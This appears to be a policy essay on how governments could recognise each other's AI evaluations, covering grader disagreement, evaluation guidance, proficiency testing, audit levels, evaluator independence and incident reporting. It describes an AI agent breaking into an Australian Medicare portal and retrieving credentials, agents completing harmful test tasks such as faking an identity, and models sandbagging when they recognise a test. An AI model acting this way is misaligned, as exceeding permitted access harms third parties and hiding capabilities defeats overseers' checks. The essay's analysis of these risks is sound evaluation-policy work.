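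Graders are more likely to disagree about whether an answer is harmful than about whether a maths answer is correct. In its second exercise, in February 2025, the network tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human graders found an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's.

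The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the model being tested gave a warning and then helped anyway. For example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer because of the warning, while the human grader thought the detailed answer encouraged a violation of the man's privacy.

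Institutes can also disagree for good reasons. Canadian graders pointed out that some of the copyright prompts made no sense in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A Canadian institute and one in a country where the poem was still protected could fairly give the same answer different grades. Better methods would not remove this disagreement, because neither institute would have made a measurement error.

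Grading was harder still in the third exercise, which tested AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. Besides the hacking puzzles, it included 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of private information. Human graders judged that one model behaved safely on 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14–35%. Two AI graders disagreed with the humans on 23% and 28% of tasks on average. They were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin.

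The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. A strict grader and a lenient one could give the same behaviour quite different safety scores.

Singapore ran the main tests in the second exercise and in the fraud and privacy part of the third. Other members ran some repeats and variations, but mostly they translated prompts, graded answers and analysed the results. These exercises therefore provide good evidence about how graders differ, but little about whether two institutes would agree if each ran a whole evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Both countries may still be able to do so.

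### What the network's guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on how to test models, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who use existing, automatically graded tests. Under the guidance, evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start. They should score every model by the same rules, but may change the prompts for each model to see its best performance.

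Evaluators should also check automatic graders against human ones, report the uncertainty in their results and keep full logs. They should record the model's version, whether its safeguards were on, and which company hosted it, because some hosts run a compressed version that performs worse. Such records would have helped the pilot's testers find out much sooner why their maths scores differed.

The guidance is most specific on elicitation. Evaluators who refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score may end up with prompts that work only on those tasks, making the score too high. The network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to refine prompts and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

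This is sound advice, but it requires many tasks. An evaluator with 200 tasks would have only 40 to 60 left for the final test, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 to 16 points. One using the 40 professional-level hacking puzzles would have only eight to 12 left. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks usually matters more than the share.

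The guidance mostly covers the tests on which institutes already find it easiest to agree, and it omits much of what governments most want to know. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, or of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents, although the network plans to work on agents next. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result, so two institutes could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

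Even for those tests, the network has not settled whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. After an earlier meeting, members had also not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose or how flexible a standard report should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for disclosing as much as possible, except details that would help someone misuse a model or let developers train on the test.

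Countries could treat the network's guidance as the AI version of good clinical practice, ICH's guideline for drug trials, but it is much less developed. Good clinical practice covers both the company behind a trial and the doctors who run it, while the network's guidance covers only the evaluator. A comparable AI guideline would also specify what a developer must give the evaluator, such as enough time and a version of the model without safeguards.

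Drug companies help draft ICH's guidelines, whereas government institutes wrote the network's guidance. The institutes built mainly on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement. Other countries are thus partly adopting rules from the country where most of the leading developers are based, though this doesn't make the advice wrong. Countries that join ICH similarly adopt rules written largely by others.

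The network's guidance is not binding, whereas good clinical practice has some legal force in Europe. The network has set no deadline for adopting its guidance and, unlike ICH, does not survey whether anyone uses it. The closest thing to an obligation is in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them.

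### Testing the testers

Laboratories in other fields check each other with proficiency tests. An organiser might send portions of the same water sample to 20 laboratories and ask each to measure the lead in it. The organiser decides in advance how close a result must be to count as good. The international standard for testing laboratories requires them to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons between laboratories, according to Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024).

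The organiser then has to separate normal variation from real problems, such as a badly calibrated instrument. VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World* lists the statistics that organisers typically use. One of them, which I will call E, divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

E = difference ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties of the two results, which are margins wide enough to cover chance variation about 95% of the time.

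Suppose two institutes each test the same model's hacking ability on 200 independent tasks. The first finds a success rate of 52% and the second 64%. Their governments both consider a model dangerous if it succeeds on at least 60% of such tasks. Each result has an expanded uncertainty of about 7 points, so E = 12 ÷ √(7² + 7²), or about 1.2.

A value above 1 means that the institutes' results differ by more than sampling error would normally explain. If both were measuring the same underlying success rate, chance would produce such a value only about once in 20 comparisons. The institutes probably tested the model differently, which matters a great deal here because they reached opposite verdicts.

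The first institute's margin of error runs from 45% to 59%, so a government that saw only its report would be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold. The second institute's runs from 57% to 71%, so it can't be sure that the model is above the threshold, but it couldn't call the model safe either.

If each institute ran only 100 tasks, the same two scores would give an E of about 0.9. The verdicts would still be opposite, but chance could explain the difference, so the institutes should run more tasks before looking for a flaw in each other's methods. A low E can therefore mean either that two institutes agree or that neither has measured very precisely.

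On the pilot's reading test, the British score was 73.3 ± 0.4 and the American score was 82.7 ± 0.3. If those margins are standard errors, doubling them gives approximate expanded uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6 and an E of 9.4, so chance explains almost none of the gap between the scores.

E doesn't show which institute is right. With a water sample, the organiser may know the true lead level because it added the lead itself. Nobody knows a frontier model's true hacking ability, so the institutes would have to compare methods, for example by running each other's tasks and reading each other's transcripts.

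An organiser could get closer to a known answer by training a small model to have a skill that appears only with the right prompting, then seeing which institutes find it. This would directly test elicitation, the part of an evaluation that a foreign government finds hardest to judge. An institute that missed the planted skill would be a poor judge of whether a new model had a dangerous one.

None of the network's exercises was a proficiency test in this sense, because they aimed to improve methods and set no standard that an institute could fail. That was reasonable for new institutes still learning how to test models. But a government deciding whether to rely on another's results needs to know which institutes would pass such a test.

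### When both institutes are wrong

A proficiency test can miss an error that every institute makes. One likely source of such an error is that models can sometimes detect a test, for example because a task looks artificial or a tool does not work like the real one. The model may then behave differently than it would with an ordinary user.

In the third exercise, one task required an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, but described the task as an exercise and warned people to use "such simulations responsibly". Graders noticed at least two cases like this for one model in English and at least five for the other. There may have been more, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers cannot yet measure that reliably.

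In these cases, the agents did harmful things in the test, perhaps because the situation did not look real. They might have refused a real request, in which case the test made them look more dangerous than they were. A test could also make a model look less dangerous than it is, if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test or does badly on purpose to hide what it can do.

Suppose a model can do 70% of a set of hacking tasks but holds back whenever it recognises a test. Two institutes each measure 50%, so their results match, and both wrongly conclude that the model is below a 60% threshold. Adding a third institute with similar tests would only make everyone more confident in that conclusion.

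Institutes can share other errors. If they use the same lenient AI grader, they will miss the same harmful answers. If a model has seen a public test's questions during training, it will score too high for everyone who uses that test.

Agreement is stronger evidence when institutes have used different tasks, tools and graders. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them explain publicly where their conclusions differ. This is good advice for governments as well, because others may learn more from two institutes that disagree and say why than from two matching scores.

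### Whether to fix the methods now

One argument for adopting common methods soon is that small differences in software and instructions moved scores by several points in the pilot. A government can't rely on another's result if it doesn't know whether two models scored differently because of the models or the testers. Common methods would also discourage regulator shopping, since a developer would gain less by choosing an institute known for weak elicitation. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI expects agreement on methods to make evaluations easier to compare.

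The case for flexibility is that models change faster than standards. The pilot's testers acknowledged that their maths and reading tests were probably already too easy to distinguish between leading models. Developers can also train their models to do well on a fixed test, and a prompt that brings out one model's full ability may work badly on another. If all institutes had to use the same method, their results would share its flaws, and none of them would run a different test that might reveal those flaws.

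Both sides are right about different parts of an evaluation. Institutes could agree now on how to record and report their work, including the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether safeguards were on. They could also use the same scoring rules when they run the same test. They could do all this without agreeing on the best way to elicit a model's abilities, and it would make their disagreements much easier to understand. Requiring a minimum level of effort in elicitation would be better than requiring a fixed procedure, because an institute that finds a better way to bring out a dangerous ability should be free to use it.

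Institutes would still need some shared tasks to calculate anything like E. They could keep a small shared set secret and run it alongside their own tests. NIST already runs a similar programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data, although its first tasks involve image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The institutes could replace only part of the shared set each year, so that the tasks stayed difficult and new results could still be compared with old ones.

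## How a government could check another country's AI evaluators

Two institutes can agree on a score even if one depends on developers' goodwill or lets ministers suppress bad results. Before the FDA accepted European factory inspections, it examined the inspectorates as well as their reports. A government could assess a foreign AI institute the same way. No government appears to have published criteria for this, but drug inspection and recent proposals for auditing AI developers suggest seven things to check.

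| What to check | Evidence an assessment team could ask for |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The law or order that created the institute, and what it can demand from developers |
| Staff and computing power | Budget, staff turnover, testers' past work and computing time used per evaluation |
| Access | Agreements with developers, and a list of the model versions tested with safeguards on and off |
| Time | The dates when the institute received each model, reported on it and saw it released |
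| Independence | Funding, shareholdings, job moves, and who can change or withhold a report |
| Security | Staff vetting, and the results of attempts to break into the institute's own systems |
| Results | A log of serious findings, developers' responses and any retests |

### Mandate, money and staff

The EU's AI Office has the strongest mandate, since its findings can lead to fines, but that does not make it good at testing. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reported that by March 2025 the AI Office had not run a technical evaluation, while the British institute, which cannot compel developers, had evaluated 16 models. An assessment team would need newer evidence on the AI Office, whose testing powers took effect in August 2026.

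CAISI, the American centre, has no law of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to give it one, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. A partner that assessed the centre in March might have had to repeat the assessment by the summer.

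The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

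*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very loosely that a basic outside assessment of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. At $1 million each, the American centre's whole $10 million budget would pay for about ten of the deeper assessments, or two a year for each of the five developers it has agreements with, leaving nothing for research or standards.

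The House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. A foreign government should care about that cap at least as much as the budget, because evaluation results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

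### Access and time

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers, like ordinary users. Government institutes had begun to test deeper access, such as to a model's written reasoning and the developer's internal documents. The terms of access are usually set in confidential contracts that regulators rarely see. A foreign assessment team would need to read those contracts, so mutual recognition could not make much progress until developers agreed to share them.

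The dates in the table would show whether testing came early enough to influence the release and when an institute had run out of time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, once CAISI has enough expertise, it should evaluate the most capable models before release, within a deadline set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model anyway. A deadline is reasonable, since an underfunded CAISI could otherwise delay a product indefinitely, but it would let developers benefit from the lack of funding. A partner country would have to be careful not to treat an unfinished evaluation as a pass.

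### Independence from developers and ministers

Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for fees, and compete with them for staff. An assessment team could check which of an institute's staff own shares in AI companies, which have recently worked for one, and whether they tested their former employer's models.

Political independence is harder to assess. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. One was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office reportedly asked developers in September to keep new models from British testers. The centre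 has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a foreign government would have good reason to worry about altered or muted findings.

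The British institute is not independent of ministers either, since it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This need not rule out recognition, because the FDA also belongs to a government department. Recognition should depend on whether a minister can change a result. To check this, assessors could compare the testers' drafts with the final reports, count the reports that officials withheld and ask who made each decision.

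### Security

An institute that tests unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards removed, is an attractive target for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect any organization with early access to every leading developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency.

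An institute's security also affects its access to models, because developers will hesitate to share them with an institute that might leak them. An institute won't want to show a foreign team every weakness in its defences, but it could show that outside specialists had tried to break in and that it had fixed the weaknesses they found.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

An institute can be skilled and independent and still have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for evidence that companies act on what outside evaluators tell them. It collected 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard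 by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a step such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

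The real response rate is probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher. The other 86% would include any warning that led a developer to quietly fix a flaw before release, and much of the British institute's work is meant to produce such fixes. Some companies may also have responded publicly without crediting the evaluator.

Like the researchers, though, a foreign government cannot see private fixes. It could ask the institute for a confidential log that gives the date of each serious finding, what the developer changed and whether testers checked that the change worked. The developer or the institute's lack of legal power might be to blame for a poor log, even if the testing was excellent. The foreign government could still use the institute's results, but it should not assume that anyone had dealt with the dangers.

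### Ways to check an institute

Accreditation would be the easiest check to extend to many countries. A national accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods and records against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. These bodies also assess each other under an arrangement set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, so a government can rely on a laboratory accredited in another member country without visiting it.

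Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out particular tests competently, but not that they are the right tests. Few tests of dangerous AI abilities have settled methods, so accreditation would work best for fixed, published tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest consistent ways for Britain and the EU to accredit organisations that develop evaluations, and list mutual recognition of evaluation results as an option. They would keep tests that need sensitive information separate.

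A government could also send observers to watch the institute at work, as foreign experts do when a drug inspectorate applies to join PIC/S. If a model fails a hacking task, for example, an observer could see whether the testers check the test for faults or just record a failure. Developers might not want foreign officials present while an institute tests an unreleased model, so the institute could demonstrate its testing on an open model instead. That would show much about the institute's skill but little about how it handles pressure from a developer.

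A government could exchange staff with the other country's testing institute. Someone who works there for six months will notice if managers cut tests short or soften reports, which a visiting team could easily miss. Exchanges also help a joining country raise its own standards, because its testers come home with new skills. But a small institute may struggle to spare staff, and the host may keep visitors away from classified work.

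The fourth tool is to repeat some of the institute's evaluations. Suppose a fifth of them contain a serious error and a repeat would always reveal it. Checking five at random would give a 67% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8⁵), and checking 14 a 96% chance. If only one in 20 were faulty, checking 14 would find at least one about half the time. The foreign team has to choose the sample so that the institute can't offer only its best work. The team also needs the original logs and access to the same model version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

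A government would learn the most about whether an institute's results are right by observing its tests and repeating them. These are also the most expensive checks, so it would make sense to concentrate them on tests of the most dangerous abilities and accept accreditation for simpler tests.

### What different audits allow an auditor to claim

A recognising government also needs to know how thorough a particular assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, auditors get more time and access, and rely less on the company's unverified claims.

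| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several model versions, some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | The ability needs skilled elicitation, or the company hid something |
| 2: moderate | Months; some view of the system's inner workings, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced some of the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
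| 3: high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Highly sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several teams, short-notice inspections and hardware checks | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Auditors could already work at level 1 when the paper appeared in January 2026. One early example was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. The paper recommended level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and predicted that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. The upper two levels would need new technology and, according to the paper, might be possible in 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

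An audit at the first level reveals very little about a company as a whole. An auditor may correctly find that the public version of a model is well protected, even though the company's engineers use a more capable version internally with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about one part but wrongly takes it to represent the whole. A foreign government could make the same mistake by accepting a test of a model as evidence about its developer.

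Stating the level on every report would help prevent this. Governments could agree, for example, to recognise only level 2 audits for the most capable models. The 30 days the US government can get with a model under the June order might be enough for level 1. Level 2 would take months, so most of that work would have to happen earlier or cover the company's general practices.

The levels could also mislead because, as with Common Criteria certificates, two audits at the same level could be quite different. Auditors choose which records to sample and which abilities to test, so a government would still have to check the auditor and read what the audit covered.

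### Private evaluators

Government institutes are too small to do all this work, so private evaluators will probably do much of it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already expanding their work with outside evaluators, but also reports many doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes how close some of these ties are. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. A former Anthropic employee also recently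 moved to METR.

Ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid in a small field, and people who have built frontier models are often the best at testing them. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer might leave only unqualified evaluators. It would be more practical to require evaluators to disclose their ties and bar them from cases involving a recent employer or close relative.

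Even evaluators that refuse developers' money may need their cooperation. METR labels its 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships with the developers, whereas it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement. A foreign government could ask for this label on every report, since adding it takes very little effort.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

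In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggests two measures against "evaluator shopping", the AI version of regulator shopping. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could also assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

Suppose four of five evaluators miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time, and the fifth misses it 60% of the time. A developer that wants a clean report will choose the fifth, so the danger goes unnoticed in 60% of cases. Assigning evaluators at random reduces this to 20%, and also using ratings to remove the weak evaluator reduces it to 10%.

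The ratings would be only as reliable as their criteria. An evaluator can publish sound reasoning and still be poor at elicitation, and one that does excellent classified work may have little to publish. Testing whether evaluators can find a skill planted in a model would also help.

Mutual recognition could also let developers avoid randomly assigned evaluators. If one country assigns evaluators at random and another lets developers choose, a developer can get evaluated in the second country and have the first accept the result. To prevent this, the countries would need a shared pool of evaluators, or a rule that they recognise a result only if the developer did not choose the evaluator.

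Anthropic would also require evaluators to disclose their funding and shareholdings. It suggests that the industry could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on a single client. Evaluators could generally publish criticisms as long as they protected confidential information.

OpenAI's blueprint would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year, under common standards that allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". CAISI would also certify the organisations that carry out separate technical assessments. This is close to mutual recognition of evaluators, but OpenAI does not explain how another government would decide whether a CAISI certificate was good enough.

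Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, so they have a stake in how strict those rules are. OpenAI would save money if one audit satisfied several governments, and it would benefit from the deadline for CAISI's evaluations. It also wants the centre to recommend changes to a model without the power to block its release. Anthropic has less to gain from random assignment because it would lose its choice of evaluator, so that proposal is harder to dismiss as self-serving. Sharing audits could also serve the public, because there are few good evaluators and repeating the same work in every country would waste their time.

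### Would allies accept an American body?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays for and a government agency supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

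Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. They compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and Tabassi are former officials in American national security and standards agencies, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate foreign resistance. But this is a prediction, and they cite no ally that has refused.

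Industry funding alone might not stop a government from accepting another country's evaluators. European governments accept device certificates from certifiers that manufacturers pay, and the South African drug regulator gets more than half of its revenue from application fees. The body's American origin may be a greater obstacle, especially after the White House held up British access to new models in September. An ally would rely on evaluators paid by American companies and supervised by a government that wants those companies to succeed.

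Nguyen and colleagues propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Allied governments would have reserved seats, which would give them some influence over the standards. They would still need to observe evaluations and repeat a sample of them to know whether the body applied the standards properly.

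## Keeping a recognised evaluation valid after a model is released

An evaluation describes a model only as it was when the institute tested it. A developer can replace the model behind an AI service within days, or keep the model but change its safeguards, its tools or who can use it. Any of these changes can make the service more dangerous than the evaluation suggests, so a country that accepts a foreign result needs to know when that result stops applying.

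### What exactly was tested

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well drug-style approval would suit frontier models. Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works for drugs partly because the product is clearly defined. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so doctors' reports about them all provide evidence about that molecule.

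A frontier model is less fixed, because its developer can train it further and other companies can build it into software that lets it browse the web or run code. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that makes a well-informed decision about the original model but never sees the modified one. Reports of harm are also harder to combine. If a bank and a hospital use differently modified versions, a failure at the bank may be weak evidence about the risk at the hospital.

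Carpenter and Ezell worry less about this obstacle than about enforcing the rules and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk. They think these conditions could improve, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

Drug approval need not be a single decision about a fixed product, because drugs change after approval too. Companies move production to new factories, and doctors discover side effects that the trials missed. Regulators can respond by inspecting factories, ordering more studies, changing the label or taking the drug off the market, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. But regulators don't always follow up well. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies (31%).

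### How drug regulators handle changes and defects

In the United States, a company that wants to change how it makes an approved drug must first judge how much the change could affect the drug. It needs the FDA's approval before selling a drug made with a major change. For many moderate changes, it notifies the FDA and waits 30 days. It lists minor changes in an annual report. The EU has similar tiers. Chemists can usually check whether the altered drug still matches the approved one, for example by measuring how fast the tablets dissolve.

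Companies also have to report side effects. The FDA gives them 15 days to report a side effect that is serious and missing from the label, even if the patient was in another country. National regulators send their own reports to a shared WHO database, which can reveal side effects too rare to notice in any one country.

When a batch is defective, regulators send each other rapid alerts, ranked by how dangerous the defect is. A regulator that receives an alert can use the batch number to look for the product in its country's pharmacies. The company usually carries out the recall. The FDA cannot order recalls of most drugs, but it can request them and warn the public.

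The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU never fully worked for medicines, but it sensibly separated suspending recognition of a foreign regulator from acting against a suspect product. Either side could challenge one of the other's regulators in writing, giving reasons, and a joint committee could then suspend it. The challenging side would normally keep accepting the regulator's earlier reports unless it had a health or safety reason to reject them. Meanwhile, an importing country could protect patients immediately by holding a suspect product at the border or withdrawing it from sale, without waiting for the committee to decide whether the foreign inspectors were at fault.

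### The same machinery for AI

Governments would first need a record of exactly what the institute tested. In its guidance, the international network already asks evaluators to note the model's version, its safeguards and the company hosting it. The record should also list the tools the model could use, its standing instructions and the people allowed to use it. It could include a digital fingerprint of the model's file, which would change if anyone altered the file. A foreign government can't see which file is running on a developer's servers, so it would still need a declaration from the developer and some way to punish a false one.

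Repeating the whole evaluation after every update would make recognition nearly worthless. Governments could instead copy the tiers used in drug regulation. A developer could list minor fixes in a regular report, but would have to give notice and run a short set of tests before changing a safeguard. Some changes should require a new evaluation of the affected risks whatever the results of the short tests, such as letting a model act on outside computers, or opening it to the public when the institute had tested it only for use by a few vetted companies.

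Small updates can also add up. Suppose a model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks when the institute tests it, and both governments consider 60% dangerous. The agreement requires a new evaluation if the score rises by more than ten points, about the largest rise that chance would explain with 200 tasks. Each update adds six points. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, the model reaches 63% after three updates without triggering a new evaluation. Comparing each version with the one the institute tested would trigger one at the second update, when the score reaches 57%.

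California already requires large developers to publish a report before deploying a new or modified system, according to Legiplex (2025). A foreign government could use these reports as a warning that an evaluation result might be out of date. But the law applies to models, so a developer that connected a new tool to an unchanged model might not have to publish anything.

Incident reports should identify the model version involved, so that other countries can tell whether they have the same one. An emergency refusal clause would let a country act on a report by immediately ceasing to accept the evaluation of that version, as long as it gave written reasons. The refusal should expire after a set period unless the country renews it, which would make it harder to use as a trade barrier.

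A developer can easily recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off or going back to the version the institute tested. Recalling an open model that people have already downloaded is practically impossible. Countries should be more cautious about recognising evaluations of open models because they can't undo a mistake.

The threat of losing recognition could also encourage developers to be honest. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies want to keep the regulator's trust because much of their profit comes from new drugs that still need approval. Frontier developers release new models even more often than drug companies release new drugs. If a country required evaluations and made recognition of the next model's evaluation depend on honest reporting about the current model, a developer would have a good reason to report incidents.

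### Who must hear about an incident

In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law, Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. But the main laws on frontier models do not require developers or officials to send such reports to foreign governments.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must foreign governments be told? |
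|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state | No |
| EU | "Without undue delay" under the AI Act; two to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Not outside the EU |

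California's reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models and doesn't require that the incident happen in California. The state could therefore hear about an incident in another country before that country's government did. State officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. In urgent cases, the developer must tell an authority with jurisdiction, which might be a foreign one, though the law doesn't say so.

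Many incidents that worry governments would also fall outside the law. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* gives loss of control as an example of what developers must report, but the law counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into a foreign government's computers and hurt nobody would probably not qualify as a loss-of-control incident.

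California's law contains a small recognition scheme. The state can let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, and it must withdraw that permission if they stop being so. Governments could use the same two conditions in an international agreement. They should not copy the provision that lets federal rules qualify even if they don't require any report to California. A state that accepted such rules could lose its direct source of information, and a country that relies on foreign evaluations must keep one.

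### The Australian Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 while working on an ordinary research question. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password.

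OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of training and evaluation runs after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

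The email also turned out to be wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of this, but Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes a later company statement that the model had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI still says that the model did not reach individual patient records. Early reports will often contain mistakes, and a developer should have to correct them, but California's law says only that a developer "may" file an amended report.

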